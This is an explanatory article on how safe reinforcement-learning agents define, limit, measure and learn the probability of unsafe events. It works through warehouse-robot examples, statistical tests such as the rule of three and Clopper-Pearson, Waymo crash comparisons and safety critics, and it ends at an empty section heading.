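# How reinforcement-learning agents estimate the risk of unsafe outcomes and act on the estimate

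## Defining the unsafe event and setting a limit on its probability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for the results, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping the frequency of some harmful event, such as a crash, below a set limit. The agent does not know the probability of that event in advance, so it has to estimate it from experience and act on the estimate. The people who deploy the agent have to decide whether the estimate is good enough to rely on.

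A robot that carries loads through a warehouse can serve as an example. Its state at a given moment consists of its position, speed and load, and the locations of nearby people and shelves. At each step it takes an action, such as steering left or braking. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that picks the action in each state. Each trip is one episode, a complete run of the task, and takes 200 steps. The robot earns reward for delivering its load and loses a little for every step. The operator defines a collision as the unsafe event, or violation, and accepts collisions in at most one trip in 1,000. The usual mathematical model of such a task, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

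### Risk and the cost signal

The operator's limit concerns a probability, so the designer has to fix what it is a probability of. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, mark out a set Φ of error states, which are dangerous or undesirable to enter, and end the episode when the agent enters one. The risk of a state x under a policy π is the probability that an episode starting in x runs into an error state at some point:

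$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\exists i:\ x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x)$$

Risk in this sense concerns future events, so a robot moving at full speed one metre from a shelf has a risk close to 1 even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Ten metres from the same shelf, the risk is small if the policy brakes in time and large if it doesn't, so risk is defined for a policy as well as a state. Most earlier work on "risk-sensitive" reinforcement learning instead used "risk" to mean how much the total reward varies or how bad its worst outcomes are. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goal as fast as possible, so low variance does not indicate low risk.

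Reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate expected sums of per-step numbers, because total reward is such a sum. A probability does not look like one. Geibel and Wysotzki close the gap with a cost signal that they keep apart from the reward. It is 0 at every step, except that it is 1 once if the episode ends in an error state. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it did not, and the average of a quantity that takes only those two values is the probability of the 1:

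$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = E\Big[\sum_i c_i \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\Big]$$

Each trip scores 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. If 3 trips in 10,000 end in a collision, the average score is 0.0003, which is also the collision rate. An agent can therefore learn its risk with the same methods it uses to predict reward.

The identity holds only without discounting. Most algorithms multiply a number received i steps in the future by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that later events count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at the end of a 200-step trip counts for about 0.13 instead of 1. A policy that collides in 0.7% of its trips, always near the end, would have a discounted risk below 0.1% and seem to meet the operator's limit. Discounting can make training more stable, and Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk but checking the undiscounted risk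 against the limit.

A simpler design would drop the cost signal and subtract a large penalty from the reward after each collision. Geibel and Wysotzki grant that the best policy will then generally avoid error states, but they object that the designer does not know how much risk remains. Suppose the robot can take a fast route worth 10 points with a 2% risk of collision, or a slow one worth 8 points with a 0.05% risk. With a penalty of 100, the fast route scores 8 and the slow one 7.95, so training settles on the fast route, whose risk is twenty times the limit. With a penalty of 110, the slow route scores higher. The designer cannot tell whether a given penalty is large enough without already knowing the two risks.

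Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set height. A plain penalty worked about as well as their constrained method when they chose its weight well, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. When they trained a drone to avoid obstacles, raising the penalties made training unstable.

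Limiting risk is still closely related to penalizing it. Geibel and Wysotzki note that when reward and cost have the same discount, multiplying the reward by a weight ξ and subtracting the risk gives the same best policies as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. With a limit, the designer specifies the acceptable risk instead of the penalty, and training finds the weight. They also think it inappropriate to measure a chemical plant's yield, which the reward represents, on the same scale as an explosion that may kill people.

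### Three kinds of limit

Once a cost signal exists, there are several ways to limit it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ones, and for a signal that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise they fall into three broad kinds. Write C for the total cost of a trip, c₁ + … + c₂₀₀. An expected-cost constraint limits the average total:

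$$E[C] \le d$$

A chance constraint limits the probability that the total exceeds a set amount:

$$P(C > d) \le \delta$$

A bound on each step limits the probability of a violation at every single moment:

$$P(c_t = 1) \le \varepsilon_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

The operator asked for no contact in at least 999 trips out of 1,000, which is exactly the chance constraint with d = 0 and δ = 0.001. If every trip stops at its first collision, C can only be 0 or 1, and an expected-cost constraint with d = 0.001 is equivalent. The two constraints differ when the robot can touch a shelf, keep driving and touch it again. For example, a policy with ten contact steps in 1% of its trips has the same average cost, 0.1, as a policy with one contact step in 10% of its trips. Any expected-cost constraint therefore allows both policies or rules out both, although the risk of contact is 1% for the first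 and 10% for the second.

A policy can also meet a limit on average cost while its worst episodes far exceed that limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but each of the ten bad episodes reaches four times the budget. They then tested policies on a simulated navigation task with hazards. Those trained with constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm for expected-cost constraints, had an average cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. These policies also hardly did the task, and the algorithms that did it well exceeded the budget even on average.

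An expected-cost constraint can at least err on the safe side, if the designer sets d equal to the risk limit. Wachi and colleagues give the short proof. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as Boole's inequality or the union bound. Summed over all steps, the probabilities of being in an unsafe state give the expected number of unsafe steps. Hence

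$$P(C \ge 1) \le E[C]$$

and holding the average cost to 0.001 holds the risk to 0.1% or less. The price is caution that nobody asked for. Average cost equals the risk multiplied by the average number of contact steps in a failed trip, so if failed trips average ten contact steps, the constraint pushes the risk down to one trip in 10,000. Recording a cost only at the first contact would remove the excess, but the state must then include whether the robot has already collided, or the Markov assumption fails.

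Designers accept this because chance constraints are awkward to train on. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains that an agent can use experience to estimate the probability of staying safe, but has no straightforward way to optimise its policy with respect to that probability. The paper therefore rewrites the chance constraint as a cumulative cost. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) say the difficulty arises because the constraint depends on the whole episode and cannot be written as a sum over steps.

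Mestres and colleagues' theory covers a signal that records only whether the whole episode stayed safe, but training on it tended to stall. They think this may be because the signal is so sparse. In their experiments they instead used a smoothed version of a per-step cost. Each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/T to the total, where T is the number of steps, each safe step subtracts δ/T, and the average total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps to at most δ, which implies the chance constraint by the union bound, though the converse does not hold. They also discounted, because that worked better in practice, and derived how much this weakens the guarantee. By their formula, with 200 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed limit on the probability of an unsafe episode rises from 0.1% to about 0.32%.

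### How risk adds up over a trip

A limit on each step prevents a low cost at one step from making up for an excess at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the mean cost of each decision must stay under a threshold. This kind of limit is the strictest of the three only if the threshold is low enough. If the robot faces an independent 0.1% chance of collision at each of 200 steps, it completes the trip unharmed with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The risk per trip is then about 18%, some 180 times what the operator accepts.

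That calculation assumes a fresh 0.1% chance of collision at every step, whatever happened earlier in the trip. If 0.1% is only the average over all trips at each step, the risk of a collision during a 200-step trip can be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. It is 0.1% if one trip in 1,000 scrapes along a wall from its first step to its last and the other trips have no contact, and 20% if no trip has more than one contact step.

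To guarantee a limit for the whole trip, the designer can make the per-step allowances add up to no more than that limit. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) imposes this condition on its risk thresholds, and an even split of the limit over the steps satisfies it. For the warehouse robot, an even split allows a 0.0005% risk per step, or one collision in 200,000 steps. At such small probabilities the union bound overstates the total risk only slightly, but an even split can still be wasteful because taking a risk gains more at some steps than at others. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses the example of a race car that must finish as fast as possible with less than a 0.1% probability of hitting a wall. A good plan uses most of the allowed risk where it saves the most time. Likewise, the warehouse robot should stay well clear of shelves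 in an open hall and pass close to a pallet only where the detour is long.

An agent that replans as it goes must also keep track of the risk it has already taken. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives a counterexample with a car, two curves and a crash limit of 10% for the whole drive. The planner allocates the entire 10% to the first curve, which it takes at speed 100, and schedules a cautious 70 for the second. If the car gets through the first curve without crashing, the planner computes a new plan with a new allowance of 10% and takes the second curve at 90. If it uses all of that allowance too, the probability of a crash over the whole drive is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, even though each plan stayed within the 10% limit.

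### Choices the formulas leave open

Before anyone can limit the probability of a violation, someone must decide what counts as one, and the definition depends on the task. For a walking humanoid, Mestres and colleagues required the robot's base to stay at least 0.67 metres above the ground, limited its forward and sideways tilt, and kept its centre of pressure within the area spanned by its feet. For squatting, they lowered the minimum height to 0.4 metres. For crawling, they required the base and head to stay below 0.2 metres. The warehouse operator must similarly decide whether brushing a plastic curtain is a collision, and whether passing 20 centimetres from a worker should count as a violation even without contact. A signal of 0 or 1 also does not distinguish a dented box from an injured person. Lu and Yi allow several constraints at once, each with its own cost, budget and permitted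 probability, which would let the operator set a far lower limit for injuries than for dents.

Some violations cannot be detected from a single state. For example, if a rule requires the robot to sound its horn before it enters a pedestrian aisle, its current state in the aisle does not show whether it did. Goodall and Belardinelli handle such rules with an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the relevant history, and add the automaton's state to the agent's own. Breaking the rule then means reaching a state marked unsafe, so the same definition of risk applies.

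The period that the limit covers needs as much care as the definition of the event. A robot that makes 50 trips a day, each with the permitted 0.1% chance of a collision, has a 4.9% chance of at least one collision each day and a 63% chance over 1,000 trips. An operator who finds those risks too high needs a limit per day or per year. Splitting each trip into an outward and a return leg, each with its own 0.1% limit, nearly doubles the permitted risk per trip, although the stated limit is still 0.1%. The humanoid's episodes lasted 10 seconds, and a limit over 10 seconds does not cover anything that happens later.

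Geibel and Wysotzki require the risk to stay under the limit from every state in a set that the designer picks, which may be a single starting point. Goodall and Belardinelli require this from every initial state. Limiting only the average risk over starting states is a weaker requirement. If the robot leaves equally often from ten docks, with a risk of 0.02% from nine of them and 0.8% from the tenth, the average is 0.098%. This is within the operator's limit of 0.1%, but people working near the tenth dock face eight times the agreed risk. An average can hide violations that occur from only a few states. In a small grid world in Geibel and Wysotzki's paper, a policy that maximised reward alone met a risk limit of 13% from all but two of the 25 squares outside the error states.

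Last, someone or something has to apply the definition to what happens. Goodall and Belardinelli write this step as a labelling function, which they take as given and which assigns to each state the facts that hold in it. That is reasonable in a simulator, where the program tracks every object's position. In a warehouse, the labels come from a bumper switch, a camera or a worker's report. The agent learns the probability of a label, so labelling errors distort its estimate of the risk. If the bumper misses one in five trips with a collision and never raises a false alarm, a labelled risk of 0.1% means a true risk of 0.125%, which the operator may accept. False alarms distort the estimate more when the event is this rare. If the bumper wrongly reports a collision on one trip in 500, a robot that never touches anything appears to have a collision risk of 0.2%, twice its limit.

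## What counting violations can and cannot show

Suppose the collision sensor works, training has ended and the robot drives by one fixed policy. The operator can estimate its risk by running n trips, counting the number with a collision, k, and dividing k by n. This violation rate equals the risk on average over many tests, but a single test can be far off. A robot with a 0.1% risk has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a collision, which gives a violation rate of zero. It also has a 26% chance of two or more collisions, which gives a rate at least twice the true risk.

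So the operator also needs to know how high the risk could be, given the count. A fixed method computes a 95% upper confidence bound from the count, and this bound falls below the true risk in at most 5% of tests. The standard calculation assumes that every trip has the same risk p, that the trips' outcomes are independent, and that the operator chose n before the test began.

### A test without a collision

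Under these assumptions, the probability of n clean trips is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as the risk grows. The bound is the risk at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true risk were higher than this bound, a test with no violations would happen less than one time in 20. For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.299%, about three times the operator's limit of one collision in 1,000 trips. So 1,000 trips without a collision are not enough to show that the robot meets the limit.

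There is a shortcut for this calculation. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p_U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Hence

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a bound of 0.3% for 1,000 clean trips and 30% for ten. The exact bound for ten is 26%, so the rule is conservative when n is small. An operator who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

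Solving the exact formula for the number of trips gives the length of the test. To show a risk of at most 0.1%, the robot must complete ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 clean trips, which rounds up to 2,995. At 50 trips a day, this takes one robot two months.

A safe robot will often fail this test. If its risk is 0.05% per trip, half the limit, its probability of completing 2,995 trips without a collision is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%. A robot at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time a robot needs a risk of about one collision in 58,000 trips. The test controls the chance of accepting an unsafe robot but not the chance of rejecting a safe one, so a collision during the test is weak evidence that the robot exceeds the limit.

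### Tests that allow some collisions

The same reasoning works for any count. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson, two statisticians, published the general method in 1934. Its upper bound is the risk at which k or fewer collisions would have a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

When k = 0, only the first term remains, and the formula reduces to the one for a test with no collisions. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the risk at which k or more collisions would be equally improbable. A two-sided interval usually allows 2.5% on each side.

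One collision in 1,000 trips gives a violation rate of exactly 0.1%, but an upper bound of 0.47%. The two-sided interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, a factor of more than 200. A robot with three collisions in 10,000 trips has an upper bound of 0.078%, so it does meet the limit.

Whatever the true risk is, the method gives a bound that is not too low in at least 95% of tests. The share is usually higher than 95% because counts are whole numbers. If the true risk is 0.2%, for instance, the bound from a test of 1,000 trips is never too low, since even a test with no violations gives 0.299%. The textbook formula that adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors has no such guarantee. After a test with no violations, it gives an interval from zero to zero, however short the test was.

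Allowing some collisions makes the test longer but fairer to safe robots. Each test in this table accepts a robot whose risk is exactly at the 0.1% limit about 5% of the time:

| Collisions allowed | Trips needed (about) | Chance that a robot at half the limit passes | Chance that a robot at a tenth of the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
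| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% | over 99% |

The operator has to pick a row before the first trip and test only one policy. Extending a failed test or picking the best of several candidates raises the chance of accepting an unsafe robot. Which row to pick depends on how safe the robot probably is. If the designers expect a risk far below the limit, a short test is enough. If they expect a risk of half the limit, the test needs more than a year of trips by one robot, or a month by a fleet of 13, to have an 80% chance of passing the robot.

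### How precise a count is

Showing that the risk lies under a limit is easier than measuring it. An operator may want the measurement anyway, to compare two policies or to set an insurance premium. The number of trips with a collision has variance np(1 − p), so the standard deviation of the rate k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, the typical size of the mistake as a share of the risk itself:

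$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

When p is small, the relative error is close to 1 divided by the square root of np, where np is the expected number of collisions. The precision of the estimate therefore depends on the number of collisions and hardly at all on the number of clean trips. With 1,000 trips at a risk of 0.1%, the expected number of collisions is one and the relative error is about 100%. For a relative error of 10%, the operator needs about 100 collisions, which takes 99,900 trips, or five and a half years for one robot at 50 trips a day.

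Even then, the estimate is within 10% of the true risk only about two-thirds of the time. Getting within 10% in 95% of tests takes about 384,000 trips. Every tenfold reduction in the risk multiplies the number of trips needed by ten, so the risk is harder to measure for a safer robot. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that when an event is rare enough, most of the available data contain little information about it. Importance sampling and splitting address this problem by making rare failures appear more often in simulation.

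### What prior beliefs add

The confidence bound uses only the count. A Bayesian estimate also uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of the risk is before the test. The operator multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed count at each value and rescales the result to add up to 1. For a count of violations, the convenient priors are beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b. After k collisions in n trips, the updated distribution is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k.

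Two priors are common when nobody wants to claim much knowledge. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight near 0 and near 1. After 1,000 clean trips they give different answers:

| After 1,000 clean trips | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 0.10% | 0.05% |
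| Value that the risk stays under with 95% probability | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| Probability that the risk is within the 0.1% limit | 63% | 84% |

The trips are the same in both columns, so the prior accounts for the whole difference. Before the test, the uniform prior gives a 0.1% probability that the robot meets the limit, and the Jeffreys prior gives 2%. Both priors are meant to be neutral, but with the Jeffreys prior an operator could claim a 95% probability of meeting the limit after about 1,920 trips without a collision, instead of about 2,995. When a conclusion depends on which of these priors the operator chose, there is too little data to support it. With 100 collisions in 100,000 trips, the upper values under the two priors would differ by only about half a percent of their size.

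There is also an argument for a prior that is far from neutral. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, points out that any developer would take many precautions that support some confidence in a vehicle before it first drives. The post therefore treats how much the driving adds to the claims one could make beforehand as a more realistic question.

Suppose two engineers agree that the warehouse robot's risk per trip is 0.01% unless the design has a hidden fault, in which case it is 0.2%. One gives the fault a probability of 10% and the other 50%. A run of 1,000 clean trips is 6.7 times as likely without the fault as with it, so it lowers the first engineer's probability to 1.6% and the second's to 13%. Both have good reason to be more confident than before, but they still disagree because they started with different views of the design. Only evidence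 about the design or a longer test would settle the disagreement.

### When the assumptions fail

This arithmetic assumes ideal conditions, in which nothing changes and every trip is relevant. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends such calculations by arguing that a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is plainly too optimistic. A claim that holds under those conditions can still be wrong in practice, for several reasons.

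The outcomes of trips may depend on one another. Suppose the 1,000 clean trips took place over 20 days, and the way workers stack the pallets each morning determines whether the robot can get through. In the extreme case, all 50 trips on a day have the same outcome, so the operator has only 20 independent observations and the bound is 14% instead of 0.3%. With milder dependence, if there are m trips a day and the outcomes of any two trips on the same day have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the violation rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 trips a day and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the 100,000 trips needed for 10% accuracy become about 345,000. In a simulator, replaying one trip 1,000 times with the same random numbers yields only one independent observation.

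Conditions may change after the test. Suppose the robot passed in a quiet month, but in December 5% of its trips cross a temporary packing area where its risk is 2%. Those trips alone add 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk, which is the operator's entire limit. If no test trip crossed that area, a longer test in the same quiet month would not have revealed the problem.

The risk from a single dock may also exceed the overall bound. If 100 of the 1,000 trips started from each of ten docks, the bound for any single dock is about 3%. Showing that the risk from every dock is at most 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trips per dock, or almost 30,000 in total.

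Finally, the policy may still be learning. Suppose the robot makes 8,000 clean trips during training, but the training program updates its policy after every 100. The rule of three then bounds the average risk of 80 different policies at 0.0375%, but the operator will deploy only the last one, and the bound from its own 100 trips is about 3%. If the last update raised the risk to 1%, the new policy would still have a 37% chance of completing its 100 trips cleanly, and it would add only 0.0125 percentage points to the average. Many training methods also make the agent try random actions to discover better ones, so collisions in training may come from actions that the finished policy would never take.

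### Crash counts on public roads

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating the cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went into public use.

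According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This well-known figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering it without a death, the same chance as the robot at half its limit. Measuring the death rate to within 10% would take about 100 deaths, or some nine billion miles at the human rate.

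The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. The objection is sound because deaths in the same crash are not independent events. Counting crashes changes RAND's answer only slightly, to 291 million miles.

Testing for less serious events takes far less driving. According to figures in Fortune's article, injuries on American roads were about 70 times as frequent as deaths in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would have matched the human rate. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read RAND's graph as requiring about a million miles for crashes of any kind, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. He thought crashes might be more important to test, since cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal.

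Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven about as many miles as RAND's figure for deaths. It publishes its mileage and crashes and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. Their rate of crashes with any reported injury was 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had over 1,000. With 180 events, the relative error is about 7%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

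Whether the difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate is statistically significant depends mainly on its size and on the number of crashes in the smaller fleet. The gap between Waymo's mileage and the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year hardly affects it. Waymo gives the example of an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human one. That difference would have been significant even if the human figure had come from only 10 million miles.

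At this point, statisticians worry more about errors in the comparison than about chance. Waymo must report even minor contact, while many human drivers don't call the police after a crash. To adjust for this, the company raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and notes that the share may differ between cities. The units also have to match. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed car per 100 miles. Comparing human crashes per mile with a driverless fleet's crashed cars per mile would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

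The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles. ConsumerAffairs's *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the institute's researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo's rate of crashes that meet that standard as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the institute warned that the sample there was small.

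There is less evidence about more severe crashes. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer than expected, which implies about three crashes when 58 were expected. The Clopper–Pearson method, or its near-identical version for events per mile, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 around a count of three. Even the upper end is far below 58, so the result is solid for the fleet as a whole.

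It is less solid for single cities. Waymo had no crash of this severity in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and its table shows a 100% reduction for all three. Multiplying the miles in each city by the human rate there shows how differently the three zeros should count:

| City | Crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate | 95% upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
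|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | under 0.01% | 30% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 3% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 15% | 158% |

In Atlanta, average drivers would have had no such crashes about one time in seven. The evidence was even weaker three months earlier, when Waymo (2026) announced in a blog post that its cars had had no such crashes in Atlanta, where about 1.2 would have been expected. Average drivers would have had a 30% chance of matching that record. In the same post, Waymo rightly used "statistically significant" only for its results on Atlanta's airbag and injury crashes, which are more common.

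Waymo publishes no comparison for fatal crashes alone because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* confirms that this was still so at 271 million miles. Even if none of the crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate in RAND's calculation. If all three of the serious crashes had been fatal, the bound would be 2.9. The national rate is only a rough benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

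A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes plausibly has fewer fatal ones too, but this assumes that a serious Waymo crash is about as likely to kill someone as a serious crash with a human driver. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to confirm this. The company also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The strength of that evidence depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the road.

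Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software and hardware, so they show that the fleet has been safer than human drivers on average since it began, but are weaker evidence about the version now on the road. The company says that combining versions is normal practice in vehicle-safety research and that dividing the miles further would weaken the statistics. It uses a separate review before release to decide whether a new version is ready. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. If all its cars switched to a new version with the same injury-crash rate, Waymo would need about 37 weeks to measure that rate to within 10%, and about 16 months to drive the 275 million miles without a death that RAND's calculation requires.

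## Learning the risk of each action from experience

A violation rate describes a whole policy, so it cannot guide a single choice. Suppose a pallet partly blocks an aisle, and the robot can either squeeze past or turn back and take another aisle. A violation rate of 0.05% per trip does not distinguish between these actions. To compare them, the robot needs to estimate the risk of each one in this aisle and at this speed.

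A safety critic is a learned function Q(s, a), usually a neural network, that estimates the risk of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained safety critics for three simulated tasks, one of which was to make a four-legged robot run without falling. The only safety information they gave the agent was whether a state counted as a failure. People can usually recognise a fall, even if they could not list beforehand all the movements that lead to one.

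### The recursion and the training loss

The critic relies on a simple relation between one step and the next. If the robot has not collided yet, its risk now is the average of its risk one step later. In symbols,

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,E[Q(s',a')]$$

where c is the cost signal in state s, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy picks there. In a collision state c is 1, so Q is 1 and the second term disappears. Everywhere else c is 0 and only the second term remains. With a discount factor γ of 1, the solution is exactly the risk.

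A short corridor shows how this works. It has three cells in a row, and a shelf juts out beside the third. In cell 3 the robot collides with probability 10% if it drives fast and 1% if it drives slowly, and otherwise leaves the corridor safely. In cell 2 it can drive on or turn into an empty side aisle. The policy drives fast in cell 3 half the time, and drives on from cell 2 in four trips out of five. Working backwards from the collision state, whose value is 1, and with γ = 1:

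- Cell 3, fast: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 10%
- Cell 3, slow: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1%
- Cell 2, drive on: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%
- Cell 2, turn off: 0%
- Cell 1, drive on: 0.8 × 5.5% + 0.2 × 0% = 4.4%

If the policy changed to always drive slowly in cell 3, the risk of driving on from cell 2 would fall from 5.5% to 1%, even though nothing about cell 2 had changed. The critic therefore has to be retrained whenever the policy changes.

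The robot does not know the 10% and the 1%. It has only recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a cost and a next state. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, write the usual training loss for one such step as

$$L = \Big(Q(s,a) - \big[c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,E_{a'}\,Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')\big]\Big)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the target. Q_target is a copy of the critic that lags behind the original, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. After fast driving in cell 3, the target is 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest. The number with the smallest average squared distance from those targets is their mean, 0.1.

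The risk estimates for earlier cells rise slowly after a collision. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and each update moves it a tenth of the way to its target. If a first trip through all three cells ends in a collision, the estimate for fast driving in cell 3 rises to 0.1, but the estimates for the earlier cells stay at zero because their targets were still zero. On a second trip along the same path, the estimate for cell 2 rises to 0.01, and on a third, the estimate for cell 1 rises to 0.001. Replaying stored steps many times speeds this up.

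A designer could skip the recursion and label every step of a trip with its final outcome. These labels contain no errors from the critic, but they are noisy, since a careful action early in a trip gets a 1 if the robot hits something much later. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Predictors of success trained with the recursion had lower error than those trained on final outcomes in every setting tested. But such models succeed at only 30% to 60% of unfamiliar tasks, so failures were far more common than in the warehouse.

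### What discounting does to distant collisions

Discounting makes distant collisions count for less in the critic's estimates too, so one that is certain to happen in k steps appears as a risk of γᵏ:

| Steps until a certain collision | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an estimate of 13% can mean either a certain collision 200 steps ahead or a 13% chance of one almost immediately. This ambiguity does little harm if the robot can still brake when the estimate rises, but it matters when the robot commits itself early, for example by entering a long aisle too narrow to turn around in.

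Srinivasan and colleagues used the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. They tuned the discount for each task during pre-training, together with the highest estimated risk at which the agent may take an action.

Whether discounting makes an agent look more or less safe than it is depends on what the critic predicts. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. Discounting lowers this estimate, so the agent looks less safe than it is. The paper compares discounted estimates with the true probability and finds that a correction factor makes them much less conservative. If the critic predicts the probability of failure instead, discounting makes the agent look safer than it is, which is more dangerous.

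*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) replaces gradual discounting with a fixed window of future steps. Its critic, trained on labels from recorded runs, predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the window without a failure that ends the episode. All falls within the window count equally, and later ones are ignored. If the episode length is known, the designer can also set the discount factor γ to 1 and add the number of remaining steps to the state, but then nothing dampens the critic's own errors.

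### Where the estimates go wrong

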